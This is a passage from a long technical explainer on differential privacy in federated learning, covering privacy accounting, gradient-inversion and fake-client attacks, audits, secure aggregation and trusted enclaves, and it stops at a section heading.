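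Wei and colleagues say the moments accountant requires the server to select each client independently with probability q. A dishonest server can break this rule by picking Anna's phone every round, and an honest one may be unable to follow it because phones are online only at certain times. Suppose the server wants 1% of all phones in every round, but only a quarter of them are online at once, so it selects 4% of those. If the attacker knows that Anna charges her phone every night, her 10,000 rounds at q = 0.01 become 2,500 rounds at q = 0.04. She still takes part about 100 times, but by the same formula her μ doubles to 2.6.

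With random check-ins, the devices rather than the server choose whether and when to participate. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) describes each record as participating at a random time, independently of the others, or not at all. The server therefore doesn't need to control who is online, but the analysis still relies on the device's choice being random and on the attacker not seeing it.

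### What else belongs in the total

A privacy accountant counts only the runs that someone enters. Before the final run, engineers usually try different learning rates, clipping norms and batch sizes, and each trial on Anna's record adds another set of releases. If the hospital runs the example 20 times with different settings, μ grows by a factor of √20 to 5.9, and ε grows to about 41.

The counted privacy loss is smaller if everything but the winning model stays secret. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* describes a 2019 result by Liu and Talwar: if each run is (ε, 0)-differentially private, a suitable procedure for choosing the best one has a total privacy loss of only about 3ε. Papernot and Steinke later gave a more precise analysis using Rényi differential privacy. In federated learning, this smaller bound usually doesn't apply against the server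 and the other clients, because they also receive the models from the losing runs. Tuning on public data or on other people's records adds nothing to Anna's privacy loss.

Privacy loss from retraining adds up in the same way. A hospital that repeats the training in the example every month on the same patients reaches a μ of 4.5 and an ε of about 29 after a year. Withdrawing an old model doesn't undo its share of the loss. A phone may also train several models on the same messages, such as one that predicts the next word and another that corrects spelling. Each project can report its own loss accurately without anyone reporting the total for the phone's owner.

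The count must also include smaller releases that people forget. If the hospital sets C from the typical length of its gradients, or publishes the model's error on its training records, it has used Anna's data again.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

The formulas so far apply when T and σ are fixed before training starts. Engineers often want to choose them during training, for example to reduce the noise when progress stalls. They can do this with a privacy filter, a rule that sets a total privacy budget, checks the privacy loss of each planned release, and stops training if the release would exceed the budget.

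With zCDP the rule is simple. Let ρₜ be the cost of round t, which the hospital may choose after seeing all the earlier noisy outputs. It continues only as long as

ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₜ ≤ B

The argument for adaptive composition still applies because the sum of the ρₜ never exceeds B on any path that training could take, so the whole run satisfies zCDP with ρ = B. For example, a budget of B = 0.5 converts to an ε of 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With full participation and σ = 10, each round adds 0.005 to the sum, so forty rounds use 0.2 of the budget. If the hospital then halves the noise to σ = 5, each round adds 0.02, and the filter allows 15 more rounds.

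The choice of noise and the decision to stop early must depend only on outputs that already contain noise. If the hospital stops because the exact error on its patients' records has levelled off, the stopping time reveals something about those records, and the filter doesn't count that privacy loss.

A filter can also keep a separate privacy budget for each person. Rounds in which Anna's gradient is small use up little of her budget, so the hospital can keep training on her record long after a patient with large gradients has reached the limit. Each person's remaining budget has to stay secret. This method allows more training under the same privacy guarantee, but later rounds include fewer and fewer of the unusual patients with large gradients, and the model may come to serve them worse.

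### What a reported ε has to state

An ε value means little without its δ. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a guest post on Ted's blog, Kulynych compares two Gaussian releases, one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and the other with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The second is more private despite its larger ε.

Even a complete pair of ε and δ leaves out a great deal. On its own, the example run's ε of 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows an attacker to guess Anna's membership correctly 99.8% of the time, but the best attacker against this particular procedure manages about 74%. Kulynych therefore recommends reporting μ wherever it describes the procedure well, because that one number then determines the success rate of every membership attack. In his example of a DP-SGD run, μ misstated the attacker's true options by 0.1% on his measure, while a single pair misstated them by 21%.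 The reported μ has to provably cover the run. The central-limit value of 1.31 doesn't, and matching the exact ε of 6.2 already takes a μ of about 1.35. The recommendation also excludes procedures that μ describes poorly, such as the coin-flip survey.

NIST's guidelines, Special Publication 800-226 of 2025, stress that ε can't be interpreted without the privacy unit. The registry of real deployments discussed in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) has a section on how the loss accumulates over several queries. The errors above show that a report on federated training also needs to state how the code actually samples, which observers can't see who took part, and which runs the total includes. An honest entry for Anna's hospital would give ε = 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for adding or removing one patient's record, using 1% Poisson sampling with selections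 that only the hospital can see. It would also state that the total covers all 10,000 noisy sums of one training run and none of the tuning.

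## Do attackers recover more when they see more gradients?

Extra gradients can help an attacker even when there is no noise to average away, because each one adds new equations about the same records. When Anna and Ben were in one batch, their hospital sent the averaged gradient (−3, −7, −1, −1). Dividing the first three entries by the last gave (3, 7, 1), which matched neither patient. Each patient has four unknown numbers, three in the record and the length of stay. The server therefore has four equations for eight unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of patients fit the gradient.

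Suppose the next round's model has weights (0.5, 1, 0) and a bias of 0. It predicts 6 days for Anna, who stayed 5, and 1 day for Ben, who stayed 0. Both errors are +1, so the averaged gradient is (1, 3, 1, 1), and dividing the first three entries by the bias entry gives another mixture, (1, 3, 1). Both mixtures lie on the straight line through the two true records, so the server can now compute that line. It still has to find each patient's position on the line and the two lengths of stay, and four equations remain for these four unknowns. The only solution is a patient (2, 5, 1) who stayed 5 days and a patient (0, 1, 1) who stayed 0.

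More rounds help the server only if they add equations that don't follow from earlier ones. This neuron's gradient changes linearly with its weights, so after five suitable rounds the server could calculate every later gradient itself. A batch of ten patients has 40 unknowns, but the neuron's gradients provide at most 13 independent numbers about them, however many rounds there are. Gradients from larger networks provide far more.

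### Attacks that combine rounds

Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) make a similar count for an image network in *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization*. A single gradient from LeNet-5 gives about 50,000 equations, one for each parameter, but a batch of 128 small colour images has about 400,000 unknown colour values, so most of the batch remains undetermined. Ten gradients of the same batch give up to 500,000 equations, although some of them may be redundant.

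Their attack runs a separate gradient-matching search for each of the ten gradients. At regular intervals it merges the ten unfinished reconstructions, for example by taking the median of each pixel, and restarts all ten searches from the result. A search can get stuck on a wrong image that fits its own gradient fairly well, but that image is unlikely to fit the other nine. The median also limits the effect of failed searches as long as they are a minority. With ten gradients, the attack gave better reconstructions than earlier methods that used a single gradient, for batches of up to 128 images and for full-size ImageNet photographs.

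The attack needs several gradients of the same batch. The server finds them by recovering the labels, which it did with over 97% accuracy, and then comparing the directions of gradients whose labels match. This works when a client divides its data into fixed batches and reuses them. If the client draws a new random batch each time, the same set of 128 images will almost never recur. A hospital that uses all its patients' data in every round always repeats its batch, but that batch is very large.

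*Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied recommendation systems in which the parameters that describe each user stay private. The attacker sees only part of the gradient, which gives too few equations to determine the data. Adding gradients from other training steps reduced the reconstruction errors, and the attack remained clearly effective when the gradients came from steps up to 230 apart.

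Attackers can also combine finished reconstructions. In *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) recover people's locations from models that predict where they will go next. Their attack starts each search at the location it found in the previous round, moves implausible results onto the nearest road, and averages all its recoveries of the same point. In one test it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 43% for *Deep Leakage*, the best of five older attacks. Some of that gain comes from the road map rather than from repetition.

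Attackers can recover more from additional gradients even when no record repeats exactly. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on robots that send a separate gradient for each camera frame. Successive frames show much the same room, and reconstructions improved as the attack used longer sequences, though with diminishing returns. If the privacy unit is one frame, each frame is exposed only once, so the calculated privacy loss is small. To protect the room, the unit has to be everything the robot's owner contributed.

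### Every noisy gradient, or only the final model

Hayes and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from seeing every noisy gradient instead of only the final model. They compared two attackers who both know every record except one. The attacker who sees only the final model follows a method from Balle and colleagues, which trains 40,000 models, each with a different known record in the missing place, and then trains a neural network to work out the missing record from a model's parameters. This method recovers images from models trained without differential privacy, but it failed at every reasonable privacy setting. The other attacker runs a gradient-matching search over all the noisy gradients, and at large ε this made errors orders of magnitude smaller than the final-model attack did.

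This comparison suggests that the intermediate gradients help attackers a great deal, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the attacks also use different methods. A better attack on the final model might narrow the gap.

Hayes and colleagues then gave the attacker a short list of candidates for the missing record. The attacker subtracts everyone else's clipped gradients from each message, which leaves ḡₜ, the missing person's gradient plus noise. For each candidate zᵢ, they compute the gradient it would have produced at that step's model, multiply it number by number with ḡₜ, and add everything up over all T steps:

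score(zᵢ) = Σₜ ⟨clip(∇ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ)), ḡₜ⟩

The guess is the candidate with the highest score. If all gradients have length C, each step adds C² on average to the true candidate's score and about nothing to the score of a candidate whose gradients point in unrelated directions. The noise in one step's score has standard deviation σC². After T steps the true candidate leads by TC², while the noise has grown only to √T·σC², so the lead measured in standard deviations is

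√T/σ

This ratio also governs the membership test. The attack did equally well on networks with 7,960, 79,600 and 796,000 parameters, so model size hardly matters.

Hayes and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the success of any attack that sees all the noisy gradients. When every record takes part in every step, the limit is

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where κ is the chance of success without seeing any output, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. They tested it on 500 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, using 100 steps and ten candidates, so κ was 10%. Training changed only the last layer of a network that had already learned from ImageNet. The last column of the table comes from the formula, with σ set to give the stated ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

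| ε | Test accuracy | Limit on picking the right record out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.88% | 16% |
| 10 | 89.09% | 76% |
| 100 | 91.27% | almost 100% |
| No privacy | 93.91% | none |

At all three values of ε, the attack's success rate came very close to the theoretical limit, so a better attack could gain very little under full participation with a short list of candidates. Raising ε from 1 to 10 produced most of the accuracy in this experiment but also removed most of the protection.

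What the attacker knows matters as much as the gradients. When Hayes and colleagues left the other records' gradients in the messages, the attack did worse with four other records and failed completely with 128. A server that knows nothing about a hospital's other patients is therefore much weaker than the table suggests, unless it can isolate a patient by tampering with the model.

### The same ε, different risks

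With sampling, the missing record contributes to only some of the T steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. For each candidate, the attacker therefore adds up only the highest qT step scores, where q is the sampling rate. At q = 0.02, this did much better than adding up all the scores and came fairly close to the limit.

Hayes and colleagues then varied q, keeping the number of steps at 100 and adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. With ten candidates, as q rose from 0.01 to 0.99, the limit on the attack's success rate rose from about 0.20 to about 0.35, and the actual rate rose from about 0.15 to about 0.32. All these runs have the same ε and δ, so ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction.

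One reason is that, at q = 0.01, a record has a 37% chance of not being in any of the 100 steps, in which case an attacker can only guess. Another is that ε depends mainly on rare outputs, such as those from a run in which the record takes part several times and the noise happens to point in a revealing direction, while an attacker's average success at choosing among ten candidates depends much more on typical runs.

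### How long does a secret stay protected?

The four-digit PIN shows how the limit changes with the number of releases. A random guess is correct with probability 0.01%. The earlier limit, based on Rényi differential privacy, covers T releases if ρ = T/(2σ²). The table compares it at σ = 10 with the tighter limit of Hayes and colleagues, assuming the PIN's owner takes part in every round.

| Releases T | Rényi-based limit | Tighter limit |
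|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 29% |
| 1,840 | none | 72% |
| 10,000 | none | almost 100% |

The Rényi-based limit reaches 100% when T/(2σ²) equals ln(1/κ), which gives

T = 2σ² ln(1/κ) ≈ 1,840

After 1,840 rounds, the weaker proof's limit on the success rate is 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. That doesn't mean an attacker can read the PIN, because the better proof still rules out any success rate above 72%, even for an attacker who knows all the other data and can compute the gradient that each of the 10,000 PINs would have produced.

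An attack could still succeed soon after the limit becomes empty, though. If the PINs' gradients all have length C and point in unrelated directions, adding up the scores would find the right PIN about two-thirds of the time after 1,840 rounds. A secret with more possible values stays protected for longer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values. An eight-digit code has 10,000 times as many possible values as the PIN, but its Rényi-based limit stays meaningful for only twice as many rounds.

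### Do later gradients reveal less?

Several studies suggest that real gradients leak less as training goes on, although privacy accounting adds the same loss for every full-length gradient, whether it comes from the first round or the last. Li and colleagues found that the gradients of a LeNet were about a hundred times shorter after 100 passes through the data than after the first. They also ran the *Deep Leakage* attack on AlexNet, another image network. When AlexNet was untrained, the reconstruction improved steadily as the attack ran. After 40 passes of training, the reconstruction ended further from the true image than the random noise it had started from. Deng and colleagues also found their attack strongest early in training, and Zheng and colleagues saw reconstruction errors rise as the model converged.

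Early gradients can be hard to attack, however. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues report that existing attacks perform poorly when the model's initialisation varies, mainly because this changes how many entries of the gradient are zero.

Even a short gradient can still reveal a patient's data. If the model eventually predicts a stay of 4.99 days for Anna, her error is −0.01 and her gradient is (−0.02, −0.05, −0.01, −0.01). Without noise, dividing by the last number still recovers her inputs, (2, 5, 1). With Gaussian noise and C = 1, the same gradient adds only about 0.3% as much to ρ as a gradient of length 1. Convergence therefore protects Anna much more reliably when the hospital also adds noise. Patients whose stays the model still predicts badly benefit less, because their gradients stay long.

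Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found the opposite trend in image quality. They simulated hospitals training a chest X-ray classifier for 100 rounds, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Reconstructions from late rounds, such as round 90, were sharper and showed more anatomical detail than early ones. The researchers suggest that the later model had learned better visual features, and that unusual images still produced large errors. When training started from random weights, the reconstructions were less likely to be recognisable.

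Reconstructions can get sharper without leaking more private data. For most of the simulated hospitals, the late reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays but matched no image in the training set. The attack could reliably identify the training image of only one hospital, which had a single image and took one step on it per round. For that hospital, the later reconstructions did reveal more.

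The attack also used batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages that many image networks keep of their internal values. The clients sent these along with their updates. The statistics don't shrink towards zero as the gradients do, which may help explain why the attack kept working late in training.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Gradient matching gets harder as gradients shrink, but a pretrained model and extra statistics can make up for this, at least when each update is computed from very little data. Zheng and colleagues respond to the higher risk early in training by adding more noise in rounds where their attack works well and less in the others. This is sensible against that attack, but a different attack may work best in the rounds with the least noise. A malicious server could also send an untrained model late in training. Counting the same privacy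 loss for every round covers both cases.

### Measuring the loss from outside

Reconstruction is a demanding test, and an attack can fail even when ε is large. To check the privacy accounting itself, researchers use audits, which attack membership instead. The auditor plants an artificial record, called a canary, in the training data and measures how well an attacker can tell whether it was there. If δ is negligible, *UniAud* (2025) gives the conversion as

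ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR)

TPR is how often the attacker says "present" when the canary is there, and FPR is how often they say so when it isn't. A TPR of 60% and an FPR of 3% would mean that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. The true privacy loss lies between the audit's lower limit and the accountant's upper limit if both are correct.

The simplest audit trains the model many times with the canary and many times without it. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that this method approaches the true ε if the auditor chooses the right pair of datasets and runs it often enough, but this can take a great deal of compute. If 1,000 runs without the canary produce no false alarm, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 0.3%, so even a perfect attack proves only that ε is at least 5.8. To prove an ε of 8 this way, the auditor would need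 about 9,000 runs without a false alarm.

Early audits by repeated training used ordinary membership attacks and poisoned records. According to *UniAud*, a subsequent audit showed that the accounting for DP-SGD is tight for an attacker with every power the definition allows. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports that later audits often came within 30% of the theoretical ε, including some in which the attacker saw only the final model.

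Another kind of audit needs only one training run. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries, puts some of them in the training data, and uses the run to guess which ones were included. With high probability, these audits don't report more than the true ε. They can report much less, though, and tests on particular algorithms suggest that more data doesn't always narrow the gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each canary's presence as a bit sent through a noisy channel, and gets tighter results by modelling the full range of the attacker's possible error rates.

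*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier one-run audits also lost information by turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, however strong the evidence was. The new audit keeps the scores. Like the reconstruction attack, it adds up how far each round's noisy gradient points in the canary's direction. These totals follow nearly normal distributions, one for the canaries that took part and one for those that didn't. The auditor estimates the centre and spread of both, allows for sampling error, and calculates ε from these estimates.

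The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with 5,000 canaries, which lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The correct ε was 8. The table also shows results for training runs in which they introduced mistakes that raised the true ε above the claimed 8.

| Training run | True ε | Agrawal and colleagues | Earlier audit (2025) | Earlier audit (2023) |
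|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 6.65 | 4.70 | 3.33 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 9.78 | 6.65 | 4.32 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 16.16 | 9.37 | 5.53 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping norm | 21.98 | 15.84 | 9.40 | 5.54 |

In the second row, doubling the number of steps raised the true ε by 52% and the audited ε by 47%, so an attacker can use the extra gradients that the accountant includes in the privacy loss. Only the new audit detected this mistake, because the other two gave values below the claimed 8. Across all the privacy levels that Agrawal and colleagues tested, their audit recovered between 63% and 84% of the theoretical ε.

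These numbers are for an unusually exposed participant. Each canary's gradient has the full length C and lies along a single coordinate, where the real data hardly interferes with it. The auditor also sees every noisy gradient. Most patients would be much harder to detect. The result also depends on the scores being nearly normally distributed, as they were in the tests.

One-run audits are especially useful in federated learning because few projects could have thousands of phones repeat a whole training run. Agrawal and colleagues describe two earlier federated audits. Maddock and colleagues' audit estimates the privacy loss in each round, while Andrew and colleagues' audit estimates it for a complete run. The latter compares the canary's direction with the direction of the noisy updates and uses the highest score from any step. In tests on training methods with correlated noise, Agrawal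 and colleagues obtained higher lower bounds by combining the evidence from all the steps.

An audit can also find almost no privacy loss when the theoretical bound is high. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes a filter that uses the current, privately trained model to score records and remove outliers. Each record's score depends on the other records only through that model, so two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one after filtering, and the proved ε stays the same. The filter reduced the audited ε to nearly 0, with very little loss of accuracy, in tests where only the final model was visible and the canaries were made from real or mislabelled images.

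According to the paper, the filter may make training much more private than anyone can yet prove, or existing audits may be too weak to detect the remaining privacy loss. The filter removes the kind of record that auditors plant, so a low audit result is weak evidence that an ordinary patient, whose record stays in the data, is protected. A hospital can use an audit to discover that its software ran twice as many steps as planned, but a low result doesn't justify reporting a smaller ε.

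## Who adds the noise, and who can see the gradients?

Suppose Anna's phone and 9,999 others train a keyboard model together. The ε guarantee for this training protects her only against certain observers, and where the noise is added determines which ones.

In local privacy, each phone clips its update and adds noise with standard deviation σC before sending it, so the server never sees an update without noise. In central privacy, the phones send clipped updates without noise, and the server adds a single draw of noise with standard deviation σC to their sum. The server therefore sees Anna's exact clipped update, and the guarantee limits only what people who receive the resulting models can learn about her data. In distributed privacy, each phone adds a small share of the noise, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the total.

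The privacy unit here is everything one phone contributes. Removing a phone means replacing its update with zeros, so the number of messages stays the same.

### The price of distrust

Under local privacy, the server averages m updates that each carry an independent draw of noise. The variances add, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation √m·σC, and dividing by m gives the noise in the mean. Under central privacy there is only one draw to divide:

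local: σC/√m    central: σC/m

For the same σ, local privacy therefore puts √m times as much noise into the model's update, or 100 times as much for 10,000 phones. With σ = 10 and a small model of 10,000 parameters, the mean update has length at most C, while its noise has a length of about 0.1C under central privacy and 10C under local privacy. To match the central noise level, a project using local privacy would need m² phones in each round, or 100 million.

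Distributed privacy avoids this problem. Each of the m phones adds independent noise with standard deviation σC/√m, so the noise in the total has standard deviation σC, the same as if a trusted server had added it.

Privacy losses add up over T rounds in all three arrangements, but the total depends on the observer. In the table, the same 10,000 phones take part in 100 rounds, with σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

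| Arrangement | Noise in the mean, per parameter | ε against the server | ε against people who see only the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.1C | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| Central | 0.001C | no limit | 4.4 |
| Distributed | 0.001C | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Local privacy loses accuracy because it adds far more noise than a reasonable guarantee against outsiders requires. Outsiders see only averages that contain all 10,000 draws of noise, so the bound on privacy loss to them is 0.03. With less noise, though, the bound for the server would rise above 4.4.

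*How to DP-fy Your Data* calls local privacy for whole users "currently not practical" on phones, and Google has mostly used central privacy. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty keyboard language models with an ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees assume that the server honestly adds the noise. Google also used distributed noise for a model that helps Android users select text. The system couldn't choose phones at random, so it got no privacy amplification from sampling, and the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. The engineers could only test whether the model had memorised secrets.

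### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation usually works with random masks that cancel. Suppose three phones hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and do their arithmetic modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. They agree on the masks 38, 91 and 71, which add up to 200, or zero modulo 100. The phones send 42, 98 and 73. Each of these looks like a random number between 0 and 99, so it reveals nothing on its own. The server adds them to get 213 and keeps the last two digits, 13, which is the correct total.

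The masks need whole numbers, while gradients and Gaussian noise are continuous. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, solved this by scaling each update and rounding its values at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise. They draw the noise from a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers. Rounding can make an update slightly longer than C, and the sum of many of these draws doesn't have quite the same distribution as a single draw with the same total variance, so their privacy analysis accounts for both. In their experiments, 16 bits per parameter were enough to nearly match the accuracy of central Gaussian noise.

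The guarantee counts only the noise of trustworthy clients. If h of the m phones add their shares and the rest don't, the total has a noise multiplier of σ√(h/m), and one round costs

ρ = m/(2hσ²)

If half the phones add no noise, the privacy loss doubles. Kairouz and colleagues call this graceful degradation, which is fair as long as most clients are honest. If Anna's phone is the only honest one among 10,000, the privacy loss is 10,000 times as high, and the 4.4 in the table becomes about 5,400.

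### Full noise from every client

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) proposes a system, DDP-SA, that uses secret sharing in place of masks. Each client clips the gradient of every example, sums the results and adds Laplace noise. It then splits each noisy number into random pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each of several intermediate servers. Anyone missing even one piece of a number learns nothing about it. Each intermediate server adds up the pieces it receives from all the clients and sends the subtotal to the main server, which combines the subtotals.

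In DDP-SA ("distributed differential privacy via secure aggregation"), each client adds all the noise that its own ε requires, so despite its name the scheme is local privacy with secure aggregation on top. The noise affecting the model is still larger by a factor of √m, but a client keeps its formal guarantee even if all the servers collude.

The experiments were tiny, with two to six clients fitting the three-parameter equation y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 to synthetic data. The model explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data without noise, 96.7% with DDP-SA and 93.6% with local privacy alone. Nothing in the design explains why DDP-SA did better than local privacy alone, though Wei and colleagues count this as an advantage of DDP-SA. Both methods added the same noise with the same settings, and secure aggregation returns the same total as ordinary addition. The difference may come from chance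 or from the implementation.

The paper states a privacy budget of ε = 0.1. It suggests dividing a total budget over many rounds, either equally or with more for the early rounds, when gradients tend to be larger, but its experiments use the full 0.1 in every round. The paper gives both 2,436 and 1,218 as the number of rounds to convergence, and only 1,218 fits its training time of 203 minutes at 10 seconds per round. For 1,218 rounds and δ′ = 10⁻⁴, the advanced composition formula that the paper quotes gives a total ε of about 28. For 2,436 rounds, the total would be about 47.

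By the same formula, each client would need about 150 times as much noise to make 0.1 the total ε for all 1,218 rounds. The paper's equal split would require 1,218 times as much, since it divides ε by the number of rounds. Giving early rounds a larger share of ε can require even more noise in later rounds. If each round's share were 1% smaller than the one before, the last round would have about 200,000 times as much noise as the first.

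Even the figure of 28 does not include the privacy loss from choosing the clipping norm, which Wei and colleagues set to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### Surrounded by fake clients

Distributed privacy relies on the other clients, and the server usually decides who they are. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, built an attack on this weakness. The server picks one victim for a round and fills the other places with fake clients that it controls. The fake clients send zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation then works exactly as designed and gives the server the total, which is the victim's update plus the victim's own small share of the noise. With M clients in the round, that share has a standard deviation of

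σC/√(M − 1)

The division is by M − 1 because any client knows its own noise and could subtract it from the total.

Creating fake clients on this scale is realistic for a company that runs its own system. In an earlier research project, Google's staff added 189 artificial devices to the live training of its keyboard. The server also needs to carry out the attack only in occasional rounds, so it can still train a useful model in the others. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that two or three employees might be able to do it together without their company's knowledge.

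To read the data, the server sets the weights of a fully connected layer so that each neuron responds to only a few examples. It then divides weight gradients by bias gradients, as in the attack on Anna's hospital record, although both now contain noise. The same record often appears in many neurons. In a batch of 100 images, some appeared alone in as many as 70 of the 1,000 neurons, each time with different noise. The server can discard the noisiest copies, group similar ones among the rest, and average each group. If all 70 copies were equally noisy, averaging them would cut the noise about eightfold. An attacker can therefore use repeated copies to reduce noise within a single update as well as across rounds.

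The server can also work around clipping, which limits the length of a whole layer's gradient but not how it is distributed across the layer's neurons. Boenisch and colleagues changed the last layer so that only a tenth of the neurons produced large gradients. Those neurons kept most of their signal, and the images recovered from them were much clearer. The attack also recovered film reviews by matching each noisy word vector to the nearest word in the dictionary. It worked poorly on reviews that the model already classified correctly, because their gradients were close to zero.

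Honest clients made the attack much harder. In rounds of 50 clients with 20 images each, the server could isolate 87% of the victim's images when all the other clients were fake. That fell to 40% with ten honest clients, including the victim, and to zero with forty.

The cryptography held, but the assumption that enough of the other clients were real and would add their noise failed. An earlier attack got around secure aggregation by sending the other clients models that produced zero gradients. Those clients were honest and still added noise to their zeros, so distributed differential privacy could still hold.

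The victim's local guarantee also held, since it didn't depend on anyone else, but it gave almost no protection. The main experiments used σ = 0.1 and M = 100, so the victim's noise multiplier was only 0.01. Even counting only the layer the server reads, that gives an ε of about 5,400 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Averaging the copies doesn't break this guarantee, because C limits all of them together and the privacy loss already accounts for anything the server can do with them.

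Those settings were weak to begin with. Even if all 100 clients had been honest, one round would have had an ε of about 92. With σ = 10, the victim would have kept a noise multiplier of 1 and an ε of 4.4 for that round, which is enough to defeat this kind of reconstruction. But this protection weakens as rounds get larger, because each client adds less noise. With the same σ and 10,000 clients, the victim's own share gives an ε of 92. Distributed noise is most useful in these large rounds, where an isolated client has the least protection.

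A server that creates fake clients knows what they sent, including their noise, and can subtract it all, even if every client must prove that it computed its gradient and noise correctly. A public register of clients doesn't help if the server can register fake ones. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still listed a scalable defence against such attacks as an open problem.

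### Moving the trust into hardware

Another option is to keep central noise but prevent the server's owner from seeing the updates. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read its memory. The hardware can also prove to a remote user which program it is running, a process called remote attestation.

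*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how this works for phones. The operator first publishes the program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. The enclave then issues a signed statement about the program it is running. The phone checks the signature and the hash, and sends its data only if both are correct. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the phone also checks a policy that specifies which computations may use its data and with what privacy budget.

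Fake clients achieve little here, because the program in the enclave adds noise with standard deviation σC to the total however many of the participants are real. Even if Anna's phone is the only honest one, each round adds the same 1/(2σ²) to her privacy loss as it would with an honest server.

But the program also has to keep track of the rounds. An enclave loses its memory in a crash, so it usually saves an encrypted copy of its state on the server's ordinary disk. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, explain that a dishonest server can't read this copy but can restart the enclave from an old one. The program then repeats a round it has no record of, and the server gets an extra release that isn't counted. They propose having randomly chosen clients check the enclave's state before it releases each total. The server can't be sure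 that its fake clients will be picked, and the chance that a false state passes can be as low as one in 100 million. Google's 2026 keyboard system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), also blocks such restarts.

Anna now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and whoever inspects the published program, instead of the company that runs the server. Daly and colleagues warn that hardware flaws could still expose private data. So could side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes.

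### Certifying a training run

Attestation can also prove to outsiders that a company added the noise it promised. Noise makes a model worse, so a company has a reason to leave some out. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a company that already holds people's data and has to satisfy a regulator. Most graphics processors have no enclave, or only a slow one. Training language models entirely inside an ordinary processor's enclave took 8 to 9 times as long.

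The graphics processor and the enclave therefore split the work. In each step, the graphics processor computes the clipped gradients and commits to their average. The enclave then uses a secret random draw to recompute and check the result with probability 10%. It also generates the noise and reveals it only after the commitment, so the company can't choose a gradient that cancels it. On language tasks, this added between 4% and 15% to the training time.

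A company that cheats in 50 steps gets caught with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, but one that cheats in a single step has a 90% chance of going undetected. The two processors also round numbers differently, so the enclave has to allow small discrepancies, and a company could hide small changes among them. The enclave adds up the discrepancies it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large.

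The harm from a few dishonest steps depends on how the company uses them. In tests with 50 dishonest steps chosen to improve the model, most tasks gained less than one percentage point and the largest gain was about 2.3. Membership attacks revealed no measurable extra leakage. The worst case is far more serious, because a dishonest step could make the whole average gradient depend on Anna's record, whereas one record normally has only a small effect. By Ge and colleagues' approximate formula, one such step in a run of 10,000 steps on 10,000 records would multiply ε by about 200.

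They argue that this wouldn't improve the model's accuracy, so a company would have little reason to try it. A company that wanted to expose Anna could also publish her record, because it holds the data unencrypted. The certificate is therefore good evidence against routine cheating on the noise, but it doesn't prove the stated ε or protect Anna from the company itself. The analysis also leaves out side channels, which could let the company learn which steps the enclave is about to check.

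## Can the privacy loss stop growing if intermediate models stay hidden?

Composition theorems assume the attacker sees every noisy sum. But a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' data for 10,000 rounds may publish only the last version. Researchers call this the hidden-state setting. By the post-processing property, the last version can't reveal more than the whole sequence does. For some kinds of model, it provably reveals much less, and its privacy loss levels off at a constant no matter how long training runs.

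### How later noise covers earlier steps

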